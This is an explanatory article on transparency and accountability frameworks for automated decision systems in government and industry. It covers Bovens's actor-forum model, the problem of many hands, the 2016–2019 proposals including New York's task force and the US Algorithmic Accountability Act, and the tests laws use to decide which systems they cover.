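# Transparency and accountability frameworks for automated decision-making in government and industry

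## What it means to hold an automated decision to account

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people, or that produces scores or recommendations a person uses to make them. Some are fixed rules written by a programmer, some are statistical models fitted to past cases, and some are language models. Governments use them to award benefits and pick cases for fraud investigation, and companies use them to grant loans and screen job applicants. An accountability framework is a set of duties, documents and checks meant to ensure that somebody answers for what such a system does to people.

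Most of these systems use data about a person to calculate a score, then apply a threshold to turn the score into an outcome. A welfare office scores a claim for possible error and sends it to an investigator if the score is high enough. A bank estimates an applicant's risk of default from income and repayment history, and refuses the loan if the risk is above a set level, often without anyone opening the file. A recruiter's software ranks four hundred applications, and the recruiter reads the top thirty. Nicholas Diakopoulos (2016) notes in *Accountability in Algorithmic Decision Making* that even where a person makes the final decision, the software has often already influenced that person.

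Someone also had to choose the threshold at which the system flags a claim. A lower threshold catches more faulty claims but also flags more sound ones, and a higher threshold does the reverse. Diakopoulos treats this balance as a value judgement because the two kinds of error affect different people. In one of his examples, a system wrongly classified a Boston man's driver's licence as fraudulent, and he could not work until the matter was resolved.

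A hypothetical benefits office receives 10,000 claims a year, 8,000 from people in group A and 2,000 from group B. In each group, 5% of claims contain a serious error, but the office does not know in advance which ones. Software scores every claim, and staff investigate the 1,000 with the highest scores. Because serious errors are equally common in both groups, a large gap in how often the office investigates each group's claims would need another explanation, and someone should be required to provide it.

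### An actor and a forum

People use "accountable" loosely to praise any organisation that behaves decently. In *Two Concepts of Accountability* (2010), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens calls this sense accountability as a virtue and distinguishes it from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement in which one party can call another to account. Most writing on automated decisions relies on his definition of the mechanism from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about the European Union, not software. Under this definition, an actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

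In the benefits office, the actor might be the agency or its director, and the forum might be a parliamentary committee, a court or an ombudsman. Accountability can fail at any stage. If the director publishes a brochure about modern digital services, no forum has received an account, and Bovens expressly excludes propaganda and general information for the public. If the committee receives a report but cannot question the director about it, there is no debate. If nothing could follow from a bad verdict, the director is merely volunteering information. Bovens requires that a penalty be possible, even if the forum never imposes one. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen secure redress without formal power to punish, and because a damaging appearance in front of television cameras is also a consequence.

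Forums also differ in what they look for. Bovens lists political, legal, administrative, professional and social ones. A court would ask whether the law allowed the office to select claims in this way, an audit office might ask whether the investigations recovered more than they cost, and a claimants' association would want to know how investigators treated its members. The agency can satisfy one and fail another. Bovens is doubtful about client panels and interest groups, which often lack any power to judge or penalise. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, start from moral philosophy and give the injured party a firmer place. They argue that someone harmed by blameworthy conduct almost always has a claim to belong to the forum, in person or through a representative.

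A forum judges conduct against a standard, which somebody has to set first. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, argues that accountability serves mainly to verify compliance with norms people have already agreed on, and that no theory of accountability can determine which norms they should adopt. If nobody has decided what equal treatment of two groups would consist of, calling for accountability will not settle the question. Lechterman does accept that accountability mechanisms can expose and discourage egregious wrongdoing even where people disagree about the finer points.

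### Transparency, explanation, audit and redress

Four practices support this relation, and writers often conflate them. Valderrama, Hermosilla and Garrido (2023) reviewed research on algorithmic transparency in *State of the Evidence* and found no uniform vocabulary. Some authors treat auditing as part of transparency, while others treat transparency as one of several accountability tools. Laws that promise "transparency" may therefore deliver very different things.

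Transparency here means making information available about a system's existence, purpose, workings and performance. It lets a journalist or a claimant discover that the benefits office scores claims, but it does not oblige anyone to answer their questions. Bovens regards open government as a prerequisite for accountability but not as accountability itself, since published information need not come before any particular forum.

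An explanation is an account of why a system reached its result for a particular person. A claimant who learns from a letter that her score rose because of an undeclared second job can reply that she never had one. But she cannot learn from the letter whether the office investigates group B far more often than group A, because that pattern only shows up across thousands of claims.

Finding such a pattern is the job of an audit, a structured check of the system against stated criteria. But the auditor may have no power to change anything. According to Bovens, audit offices and ombudsmen usually expose a failing and recommend improvements, then depend on parliament to press the minister.

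Redress means correcting a wrong result and repairing the harm. It is the only one of the four that changes what happened to the claimant, and Lechterman calls the absence of ways to appeal a "glaring source of injustice". It also has the most preconditions. The claimant has to know that a decision was made and have some idea of what was wrong with it. Even if she and a hundred others won their appeals, the office could leave the model and the threshold unchanged.

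### Opacity and the limits of disclosure

As Valderrama and colleagues summarise, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in 2016. The first is deliberate secrecy, where an organisation hides how its system works to protect a trade or state secret or to stop people from gaming it. The second is lack of technical knowledge, since most people cannot read code. The third is the complexity of learned models, which combine so many variables that even people with technical training cannot follow how they work.

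The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. An order to disclose can overcome secrecy, and an expert who reads the code for the claimant can make up for missing knowledge, but neither helps much when the model is too complex even for the expert. Even ordinary code can remain unclear after it is published. Lechterman reports that when the discussion site Reddit released the code behind its content moderation, prominent computer scientists could not agree on how to interpret it.

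In *Seeing without knowing*, the best-known criticism of disclosure as a remedy, Ananny and Crawford (2018) challenge the usually unstated assumption that observing a system leads to insight, then knowledge, then the power to govern it. They list ten ways this reasoning can fail. Exposure has little effect on an organisation that nobody can shame, and they note that data brokers have so far outlasted calls for openness. An organisation can also hide important information among hundreds of reams of paper. Disclosure leaves individuals to find the information and work out what it means. Even the complete code, training data and test data would show a system at only one moment, and many systems keep changing. Google's engineers had full access to their photo software when it labelled Black people as gorillas, but they could not say precisely where the fault lay.

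Ananny and Crawford conclude that people holding a system to account should look across it, at the people and institutional habits around the code, as well as inside it. In the benefits office, that would include how investigators treat a flagged claimant and whether payments stop during the investigation, neither of which may appear in the code.

Defenders of transparency reply that people cannot question a system they have never heard of. Cooper and colleagues argue that transparency is necessary, but not sufficient, for identifying who is responsible for a harm and where the harm came from. This is largely compatible with the view of Ananny and Crawford, who grant that access to code may be necessary but criticize the belief that it is enough. The remaining disagreement is about what to disclose and to whom.

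Diakopoulos has the most practical suggestion about what to disclose. Car makers publish crash-test results without publishing their engineering, and he thinks the public would usually learn more from error rates and benchmarks than from source code. He also proposes a law requiring government agencies to run test cases from outsiders through their systems and return the results. A journalist could submit two records identical except for race and compare the outcomes. This avoids all three of Burrell's obstacles to a fair extent, because the journalist never needs to see the model. *Transparent to whom* (2018) argues that algorithms need a critical audience before anyone can hold them to account, which here means people with the skill and motive to send in test cases.

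### Many hands

Suppose a benefits agency wrongly stops a payment. The caseworker followed a score produced by software the agency bought from a vendor. The vendor's model performed within its advertised error rate, and the agency chose the threshold. Another department supplied the income records without knowing that they would be used to score claims. All of this can be true and still leave the claimant with nobody to answer her.

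Political scientists call this the problem of many hands. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996 and named three further barriers to accountability: treating bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software while disclaiming liability for it. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, find that all four barriers persist in machine learning and that some have grown. A developer may build on a ready-made model that many other people helped create. Developers can also excuse a failure more easily as statistical error than as a bug, because people accept that a model will sometimes be wrong.

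Buying software as an online service divides responsibility further, because the supplier keeps running and changing its part after the sale. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in the chain beyond which a participant cannot see, which may be only a step or two away. A bias in one supplier's component passes into every application that relies on it, and customers may notice only when something behaves oddly. The law can make this worse by assigning roles that do not match who has control. European data protection law would probably treat the customer of an AI service as the "controller", the party chiefly responsible, and the supplier as a "processor" acting on instructions. But the supplier designed the system and wrote a take-it-or-leave-it contract, and the customer may be a small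 organisation with no access to the supplier's systems.

Later work describes the same pattern. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), participants in the supply chain tend to take responsibility only for the components they control. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which each participant can plausibly blame another. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds the difficult case of a risk that arises only when several suppliers' products interact, so that no single supplier created it or could have warned of it. It proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm.

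Researchers disagree about how far this can be fixed. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing a harm back through a system's components as a technical problem that engineers can address. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue that some arrangements leave nobody able to answer for a harm unless the arrangement itself changes. They drew up 20 diagnostic questions from 15 papers and 27 expert interviews and applied them to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. They found 17 of the 20 conditions the questions test for, including an agent that operated under an invented human identity while its operator remained unidentifiable. This is a single case, chosen partly because of a public incident, so it tells us little about how common such arrangements are. A benefits office is a much easier case because there is always an identifiable agency that people can contact.

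Bovens describes four ways forums can assign responsibility when many people in an ordinary bureaucracy contribute to a decision. They can pursue the organisation as a whole, the official at the top, any member for the conduct of all, or each person in proportion to what that person did. Courts and administrative watchdogs often choose the organisation, which spares them from working out who did what. This also looks like the sensible default for automated decisions. The agency or company that uses the system (the deployer) would answer to the outside world and hold its vendor to account through the contract. This works only if the contract gives the deployer enough leverage over the vendor. The deployer also has to know what its own staff are doing, so *Computer Says No* (2021) calls for accounts inside the organisation as well as to outside forums.

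### Public bodies and companies

How much accountability a deployer owes depends partly on whether it is a public body. Diakopoulos argues that a government is legitimate only so far as it answers to its citizens, while a company has no comparable mandate, though boycotts and the wish for satisfied customers may push it to be accountable too. Welfare claimants also have no other office to apply to, whereas someone refused by one bank can try another.

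The law generally requires more explanation from government agencies than from companies. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in Goldberg v. Kelly (1970) that an agency must notify welfare recipients of its reasons and give them a hearing before ending their payments. Freedom of information laws let outsiders request government records, and Diakopoulos cites a 1992 case in which the Federal Highway Administration tried and failed to withhold the algorithm behind its safety ratings for carriers. Companies generally owe reasons only where a statute or contract requires them. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, American lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, but employers can often reject applicants without giving a reason. The distinction is less clear when an agency buys its system from a company, because the vendor's trade secrets can prevent citizens from getting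 the reasons the agency owes them.

Between 2016 and 2019, researchers and governments drew up frameworks that turn the relation between actor and forum into a sequence of tasks roughly following the life of a system. Someone first has to settle which systems the rules cover and tell the public that those systems exist. Before switching a system on, the deployer studies whom it could harm. Once it is running, the deployer keeps records that outsiders can check and explains individual decisions to the people they affect. Auditors test the results for error and unequal treatment. A person who disputes a result then needs a reviewer with the power to change it, and a remedy if the deployer was wrong. Finally, regulators and courts penalize whoever skipped a step.

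## The frameworks proposed between 2016 and 2019

In May 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, a score that courts used to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had rated Black people as higher-risk almost twice as often as white people. In the same month a New York judge called a teacher's evaluation arbitrary and capricious. *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019) cites this as one of several disputes that preceded New York City's attempts at oversight. A year later a federal judge in Houston let teachers pursue a claim that their school district had denied them due process by giving them no way to check the computed scores that could lead to their dismissal.

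People in these disputes had few rights to rely on. The co-chair of a working group on algorithmic accountability pointed out in American Scientist (2017) that neither the public nor regulators could insist on inspecting such software, even when it served public purposes, and that the people affected often could not appeal. The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which includes rules on fully automated decisions, in April 2016 and began applying it in May 2018, so organisations that handled Europeans' data had two years to work out what they would have to explain.

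### Principles from researchers and a professional society

One early response came from FAT/ML, a group of researchers named after their workshops on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. Diakopoulos, Friedler, Arenas and colleagues, in *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*, address the developers and product managers who build these systems. They start from the premise that a human is always ultimately responsible, so "the algorithm did it" is no excuse. They then set out five principles:

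- Responsibility: people outside the organisation can see how to seek redress, and a named person inside it has to fix problems promptly.
- Explainability: the organisation can explain its decisions, and the data behind them, in non-technical terms.
- Accuracy: developers identify and log sources of error and uncertainty, so that they can plan for the worst case as well as the expected one.
- Auditability: interested outsiders can probe the system, with the help of documentation, a programming interface and terms of use that permit testing.
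- Fairness: decisions do not have discriminatory or unjust effects on groups such as races or sexes.

The paper builds these principles into a social impact statement, which developers write at the design stage, revisit before and after launch, and publish at launch. To check accuracy, developers verify a random sample of their data by hand and publish the error rate. If the benefits office checked 400 income records and found 20 wrong, it would publish a rate of 5%, and a claimants' association could then ask how many investigations had started from a wrong record. Developers also plan how they will retire the system.

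The public doesn't see the statement until the system is already running, which is late to object to its design. A company that never writes one faces no penalty, so the arrangement falls short of accountability as Bovens defines it.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing professionals, issued its own principles soon afterwards. Its US policy council approved them on 12 January 2017 and its European committee on 25 May, according to ACM's *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017). There are seven, which ACM SIGAI's *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017) reproduces in full:

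- Awareness: everyone involved, including owners and users, should know how bias can enter a system and whom it can harm.
- Access and redress: regulators should encourage ways for individuals and groups to question decisions and obtain redress. The FAT/ML authors had left this to the developer.
- Accountability: an institution answers for the decisions its algorithms make even if it cannot explain in detail how they work. A complex model is therefore no defence.
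- Explanation: institutions are to be encouraged to explain both the general procedure and the specific decision, above all in public policy.
- Data provenance: builders keep a description of how they collected the training data and what biases the collection may have introduced.
- Auditability: institutions record models, algorithms, data and decisions, so that someone can investigate when they suspect harm.
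- Validation and testing: institutions test their models rigorously and routinely, including for discriminatory harm, and preferably publish the results.

Data provenance is the ACM statement's most useful addition. The FAT/ML principles also call for developers to describe their training data, but the ACM statement addresses who should see the data. It prefers public scrutiny, but accepts limiting access to qualified and authorised people where privacy, trade secrets or the risk of gaming make that unsuitable. Its auditability principle also differs from the FAT/ML one because it addresses whether past decisions can still be examined. An office might let outsiders test its current model but have already overwritten the one that flagged a claimant last spring.

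The ACM statement is weaker in other respects. It has no equivalent of the social impact statement, so an institution could endorse all seven principles without producing a specific document by a set date.

### New York City's task force

James Vacca, who chaired the New York City Council's technology committee, had been unable to answer constituents who asked about the results of city software. In August 2017 he introduced a bill that would have made agencies publish the source code of systems they used to target services, impose penalties or carry out policing, and let the public test those systems. Two weeks later ProPublica and the *New York Times* reported that the city's medical examiner had used a faulty program to analyse DNA in thousands of criminal cases.

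City officials objected that publishing the source code would create security risks and help people game the systems. According to Richardson, a later draft instead required a public list of every automated decision system and its purpose, and a plan for releasing technical information. Negotiators then removed those requirements as well, leaving only a task force to study the subject. The council passed the bill 47 to 0 in December, and it became law in January 2018 without the mayor's signature.

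The task force had to make recommendations on six matters:

- which systems the rules should cover
- how a person affected by a decision could get an explanation
- how the city could find out whether a system disproportionately affected a protected group
- what to do for people harmed by such a system
- how to publish enough information for the public to assess each system
- whether the city could feasibly archive systems and their data

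Mayor Bill de Blasio appointed the members of New York City's Automated Decision Systems Task Force in May 2018. All three chairs were city officials, and the other 17 members came from agencies such as the police department and from universities and advocacy groups. The law that created the task force made its recommendations advisory and did not require anyone to disclose proprietary information or anything that might interfere with law enforcement.

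The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force spent many months on the definition of an automated decision system. The law covered any "computerized implementations of algorithms" that an agency used to make decisions or help make them. The task force's final report (2019) observed that, read literally, this could include a clerk adding up a column in a spreadsheet. Some members wanted to keep the wide definition so that no important system was left out. Others thought it would cover so many systems that the important ones would be hard to pick out. The members never agreed on a replacement.

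The task force's outside members kept asking what systems the city had. At a council hearing in April 2019, almost eleven months after the appointments, the chairs admitted that the task force had not examined any New York systems. Jeff Thamkittikasem, the chair from the mayor's operations office, testified that the city did not plan to compile a list for the task force or the public. A week later, AI Now, a research institute whose co-founder Meredith Whittaker sat on the task force, published its own list, compiled from press reports and public documents.

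The task force's final report came out in November 2019. By then members had reviewed four examples, one each from the transport, police, education and fire departments. The report recommended creating a central office to guide agencies, ranking automated systems by priority, publishing information about the highest-priority ones where the law allowed, and checking internally for disproportionate impact. Members could not agree on whether the office should have enforcement powers. They admitted that they had sometimes reached consensus by making a recommendation more general.

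De Blasio created the post of algorithms management and policy officer on the day of the report. In *Automated Decision System Task Force* (2019), the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project doubted that this would change much, because nothing guaranteed the officer a full list of systems and the city had set aside no budget. A week after the report, the technology committee's Peter Koo introduced a bill requiring annual reporting on the systems agencies used, similar to what negotiators had struck out two years earlier.

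Much of the detail about the task force's work comes from the "shadow report" that Richardson edited for AI Now and a coalition of civil-society groups. They wrote it before the official report appeared, to document the two-year process and advise other governments. The account is partisan, since its contributors had campaigned throughout for more disclosure, but the official report confirms the dispute over examples and the failure to agree on a definition. In Bovens's terms, the task force was a forum that could not demand an account, and it was led by officials of the government it was examining.

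### Singapore's framework and the European Parliament study

In January 2019, Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) issued the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, a voluntary framework for companies. It covers firms that use AI at scale but not those that only update off-the-shelf software containing some AI. It advises them on internal governance, human oversight, managing data and models, and dealing with customers.

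The most distinctive part is the method for choosing how much human oversight a decision needs. A company estimates how likely a wrong decision is to harm someone and how severe the harm would be, then picks one of three arrangements:

- a person approves each decision
- a person can adjust the system while it runs
- the system acts alone

In the worked example, an online shop decides to let software recommend food without supervision, because a bad recommendation does little harm and customers decide what to buy. The PDPC adds that the shop should review this decision later, in case the software keeps recommending sugary drinks to the same people. The framework gives no guidance on the harder case of severe but unlikely harm, which banks and hospitals probably face more often.

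The commission also advises companies to document how they trained and chose a model, keep an audit trail, and tell customers whether AI is used in decisions about them. Companies may withhold details about fraud detection or proprietary methods. If a company cannot explain a model, it can instead document that the model gives the same result in the same circumstances, although the commission concedes that this is not equivalent to an explanation. The framework is voluntary, though existing law still applies. The second edition, PDPC's *Model AI Governance Framework* (2020), narrowed the role of audits, advising companies to audit an algorithm only when a regulator asks for it and nothing else would reveal how the algorithm operates.

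Ansgar Koene and co-authors were much less confident in voluntary measures in *A governance framework for algorithmic accountability and transparency* (2019), a study published by the European Parliamentary Research Service. They found that market pressure mostly does not work in this area, and that companies tended to act when journalists or whistleblowers threatened their reputations. They also thought the GDPR would probably not be enough. The study was non-binding background material for members of parliament.

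Its four options were public education with support for watchdogs and whistleblowers, impact assessments for public bodies, regulation and legal liability for companies, and international coordination. For public bodies the authors wanted a published assessment before use and a chance for the public to challenge it. They thought the same duty would be out of proportion for most companies, and proposed to vary it with the harm a system could do:

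- If the harm could be severe and irreversible, the company would produce an impact assessment, and a new regulator could approve or reject the use.
- If the harm could be irreversible but only of medium severity, the company would accept strict liability, meaning that it would pay for harm without anyone having to prove fault. It could reduce that liability by having the system certified.
- For low-risk uses, companies could accept greater liability in exchange for lighter transparency duties.

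Companies could submit their assessments to the regulator in confidence to protect trade secrets. Certification faced a practical obstacle because international standards did not yet exist. The Research Service study estimated that the first were eighteen months to four years away.

### The Algorithmic Accountability Act

In April 2019 Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke proposed a bill to make assessments compulsory for large American companies. Wyden described it in the Congressional Record (2019) as a first step against biased decisions that affect consumers. The bill covered companies with average annual receipts above $50 million, companies holding personal information on more than a million consumers or devices, and data brokers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, would write rules requiring them to assess "high-risk"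 automated decision systems for accuracy, bias, discrimination, privacy and security. Companies would assess new systems before use and existing ones as often as the FTC thought necessary.

Companies would also have to address problems within a reasonable time of finding them, and the FTC or a state attorney general could sue companies that broke the rules. But a company could decide whether to publish an assessment, so affected people might never learn that it existed.

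The House bill did not advance beyond a subcommittee (LegiScan, *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019*, 2019). Sponsors introduced revised versions in 2022, 2023 and 2025. Wyden introduced the 2025 Senate bill in June, and the Office of Congresswoman Yvette D. Clarke (2025) announced the House companion in September.

The *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* is considerably more precise. It replaces "high-risk" systems with "critical decisions", meaning decisions that significantly affect a person's access to, or terms for, education, work, utilities, family planning, finance, healthcare, housing or legal services. The FTC could add comparable areas. The bill keeps the $50 million threshold for deployers, with an alternative of $250 million in equity value, and still covers deployers that use data on more than a million consumers. It adds vendors with receipts above $5 million, or equity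 above $25 million, if they expect a covered deployer to use their product for critical decisions. Deployers would have to tell their vendors that they are covered, which should make it harder for each to assume that the other is responsible.

The bill would require a covered company to assess a system before and after deployment, and to keep the documentation until three years after it stopped using the system. The company would send the FTC a summary before launch and every year after that. The FTC would publish a small part of each summary in a searchable database, including the decision involved and any link for appeals, while the full assessment would stay with the company. The bill also provides for at least 50 staff in a new technology bureau and allows 25 more for enforcement, apparently so that the FTC has enough people to read the reports.

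The bill still has large gaps. It relies on the FTC's ordinary jurisdiction, which excludes government agencies and banks, so it would not cover the benefits office or a bank that refuses a loan, though it would cover a mortgage company that is not a bank. Many duties apply only "to the extent possible", and a company can list those it found infeasible and explain why. The FTC would have two years to write the rules, which would take effect two years after that. The bill gives people affected by a decision no right to sue. LegiScan's pages on the Senate and House bills list no action after referral to committee, and every House sponsor is a Democrat.

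### The proposals side by side

Other proposals from these years dealt with narrower tasks or particular governments. Joshua Kroll and co-authors (2017) showed how an organisation could use cryptography to prove that it had applied the same rule to everyone. Datasheets (2018) describe where a dataset came from, and model cards (2019) describe how well a model performs and for whom. AI Now (2018) designed an impact assessment for public agencies. In 2019, Canada's government adopted a directive that requires federal departments to complete an impact assessment. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and co-authors set out an internal audit process for companies at the start of 2020.

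| Framework | Who must comply | What they produce | When | Who sees it | What follows failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAT/ML principles | Nobody; written for developers | Social impact statement | Design, before launch, after launch | Public, from launch | Nothing |
| ACM statement (2017) | Nobody; written for institutions, builders and regulators | Records, data descriptions, test results | Routinely; no set dates | Public or authorised experts | Nothing |
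| New York task force (2019) | Nobody; advice for city agencies | Reports on high-priority systems | Left to a new central office | That office; public where lawful | No agreed penalty |
| Singapore framework (2019) | Nobody; written for companies | Risk assessment, explanation policy | Before deployment, then periodically | Mainly the company; general notice to customers | Nothing beyond existing law |
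| European Parliament study (2019) | Nobody; would cover agencies and high-impact companies | Impact assessment | Before use, then regularly | Public for agencies; regulator for companies | Public challenge, refusal or liability |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act (2019 bill) | Large companies, data brokers | Impact assessment | Before use; existing systems as the FTC decides | Company; public if it chooses | FTC or state lawsuit |
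| Algorithmic Accountability Act (2025 bill) | Large deployers and their vendors | Impact assessment, summary report | Before launch, then yearly | FTC; public sees an extract | FTC or state lawsuit |
| GDPR (applied from 2018) | Organisations handling personal data | Information for individuals, risk assessment | Before processing and on request | Individual; regulator | Fines, compensation |
| Kroll and co-authors (2017) | Nobody; a technical method | Cryptographic proof of consistent rules | Before and after decisions | Overseers, affected people | Left to overseers |
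| AI Now (2018) | Nobody; designed for public agencies | Impact assessment | Before use, then renewed | Public, researchers | Public challenge |
| Datasheets (2018) | Nobody; written for dataset creators | Description of a dataset | On release | Dataset users | Nothing |
| Model cards (2019) | Nobody; written for model developers | Performance by group and use | On release | Model users | Nothing |
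| Canada's directive (2019) | Federal departments | Impact assessment | Before launch | Public | Internal government measures |
| Raji and co-authors (2020) | Nobody; written for companies | Internal audit report | During development | Company | Company may cancel launch |

### Vague terms and the burden on harmless uses

Under all the proposals, a person or an organisation is accountable for a decision, however the software reached it. Most also call for a written assessment of a system before it affects people. They differ most on who may read the assessment. FAT/ML's "Principles for Accountable Algorithms" calls for it to be made public, whereas the US Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill introduced in 2019, would have let the company decide whether to publish it.

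These frameworks are much vaguer about what would count as a bad result. Diakopoulos and colleagues say they left some terms "purposefully under-specified" so that the principles could apply widely. They tell developers to compare error rates between groups, but don't say how large a difference is acceptable or which kind of error matters more.

The benefits office example shows why this omission is serious. Suppose the office investigates 700 claims from group A and 300 from group B, and finds 60% of the serious errors in each group. It could call the system fair because it misses the same share of errors in both groups. But it has investigated 460 of the 7,600 sound claims in group A, about 6%, and 240 of the 1,900 sound claims in group B, about 13%. An honest claimant in group B is therefore about twice as likely to face an investigation. The office could publish these figures in a social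 impact statement and still announce that it had met the fairness principle, because the principle does not specify which difference between the groups counts. This is the gap Lechterman warned about.

Critics of regulation objected instead that general duties would burden many harmless uses. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the Algorithmic Accountability Act* (2019) argued that the bill's definition of "high-risk" covered too many kinds of system. New York's spreadsheet problem suggests this worry was fair. A company might also have had to do much of the assessment just to find out whether its system was risky enough to need one.

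Stapp (2018), writing for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, makes a broader case in *Whither Algorithmic Accountability?*. He argues that laws against discrimination in housing and finance already apply to decisions made with software, and that forcing companies to reveal their code would expose valuable property and help people manipulate search results. He would hold a system's operator, not its developer, responsible for significant harm to consumers. The argument about code has force against Vacca's original bill but much less against the other frameworks here, none of which requires a company to publish its source code.

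People who object that such rules are too burdensome are usually told that the duties can be matched to the risk, and Stapp accepts a version of this reply. He sorts decisions by how important they are and how complex the algorithm is. Unimportant decisions would probably need no new rules. Important decisions might require some explanation if the algorithm is simple. If it is complex, they might also require error analysis or proof that the operator followed a consistent procedure. Singapore's matrix, the European Parliament study and New York's priority ranking use the same general idea with different criteria.

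Importance is a sensible criterion, but complexity is a poor one. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in the mid-2010s, issued hundreds of thousands of unlawful debts to welfare recipients by averaging their annual income across fortnights, a calculation simple enough for a spreadsheet. Company size, which the American bills use, is also a poor criterion. A small tenant-screening firm can keep a family out of a flat as effectively as a large one, so size indicates how easily a firm can afford an assessment but little about the harm its system can do.

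The frameworks differ on who assigns each system a risk level. In Singapore the company does this itself, while New York's task force wanted agencies to do it under central guidelines. The European Parliament study proposed that a regulator set the criteria. This seems safer, because a deployer that rates its own system as low-risk also exempts itself from the work that might show the rating is wrong.

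## Deciding which systems are covered and telling the public about them

An accountability framework has to define which systems it covers. New York's task force spent months on that definition and never agreed on one. A law that covers any software that helps an agency make a decision includes the spell-checker a caseworker uses while writing a refusal letter. If the law covers only software that decides about named individuals, it leaves out programs like PredPol, which American police departments used to choose where to send extra patrols. PredPol used the type, place and time of past crimes to predict where more would happen, and marked those places as squares 500 feet (about 150 metres) on a side. It made no predictions about individuals, but people living in a marked square could expect to see more of the police than people a few streets away.

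### Three tests for coverage

Some laws define the systems they cover by technique. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies to machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce an output. This definition clearly covers neural networks, but older methods are harder to classify. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026), in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, note that the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 give linear and logistic regression as examples of methods outside the definition. Expert systems, which apply rules written by people, can fall inside it. Banks have scored loan applicants with logistic regression for decades, so two banks could refuse the same applicant on the same facts and owe her different duties because they used different scoring methods. The guidelines are not binding, and according to them no exhaustive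 list is possible, but vendors could easily cite them to argue that the law doesn't cover their systems. A fixed formula like Robodebt's income averaging would probably fall outside the definition too.

Under other laws, coverage depends on how much of the decision is automated. The GDPR has special rules for decisions "based solely on automated processing", which covers an online lender that refuses applicants without anyone reading the file. The benefits office could reply that its staff decide what happens to a claim and only use the score to guide their checks. An employer could make the same argument after hiring someone to click "approve" on each rejection. The EU's Court of Justice closed part of this gap in 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Even so, the test gives organisations a reason to add a human reviewer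 who has no effect on the decisions.

A law can also define which systems it covers by how their decisions affect individuals, regardless of the technology used. The 2025 version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act does this with its list of "critical decisions". But somebody has to judge which effects are serious enough, and the deployer usually judges first. A test based on individual effects can also miss harm to a neighbourhood, or harm that builds up from many small decisions.

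| System | Test by technique | Test by degree of automation | Test by effect on a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt's income averaging | Probably escapes | Covered where no person checked the debt | Covered |
| Benefits office's score, used by staff to pick claims | Covered for most machine learning; doubtful for a simple regression | Arguable, because staff decide | Covered if an investigation counts as significant |
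| Online lender's automatic refusal | Depends on the model | Covered | Covered |
| Map of squares for police patrols | Covered if learned from data | Escapes | Usually escapes |
| Spell-checker | Covered if built on a language model | Escapes | Escapes |

Only the test by technique is likely to cover the patrol map, and that coverage is largely accidental, since a police analyst could draw similar squares by counting last year's burglaries. It would be better to extend the test by effect to decisions about where an agency sends police, inspectors or services. Lawmakers can also use a wide test to decide which systems an agency must list and a narrower one to decide which systems it must study and audit at some expense. If the wide test includes a system by mistake, the agency then only has to write a few lines of text.

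Agencies also have to choose how much of the process to describe. Peljto and colleagues cite Murad's (2021) argument that agencies should disclose the whole decision-making system, not just the algorithm. This is close to Ananny and Crawford's advice to look across a system as well as inside it.

### Australia's duty to give notice

Australia bases coverage on how a decision affects people. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by its Privacy Act must explain in their privacy policies how they use computer programs in decisions that significantly affect people. The Act covers most federal agencies and most businesses with annual turnover above A$3 million. The regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), confirms the starting date in its *ADM Issues Paper* (2026).

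HopgoodGanim's *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*, a law firm's briefing, sets out three conditions, all of which must hold:

- The organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it.
- The decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect an individual's rights or interests.
- The program uses personal information about that individual.

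The privacy policy must then list the kinds of personal information used, the kinds of decisions that programs make alone, and the kinds that programs contribute to. OAIC's *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026), the regulator's announcement of 30 September, refers more loosely to programs that "make or inform" decisions. A program can inform a decision without being substantially and directly related to it, so readers of the announcement could expect more disclosure than the statute requires.

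The term "computer program" is broad. According to HopgoodGanim, the regulator's September 2026 guidance includes rule-based software, automated workflows and spreadsheets with automated formulas. Spreadsheets belong in the definition because a formula can cut off a payment as effectively as a neural network can. The other conditions should exclude most everyday uses, such as spell-checking. Software that drafts an email or summarises a document will not generally trigger the duty unless its output is used in a significant decision.

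A manager's signature also does not exempt a system from the duty. Coverage depends on how far the manager relies on the program, whether the manager can override it and how closely it fits into the process. Allens' *Automated decision making transparency* (2026) warns that companies also operating under the GDPR may have to disclose systems in Australia that they need not disclose in Europe. Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act* explains that the duty also applies to decisions made after the starting date by programs already in use before it.

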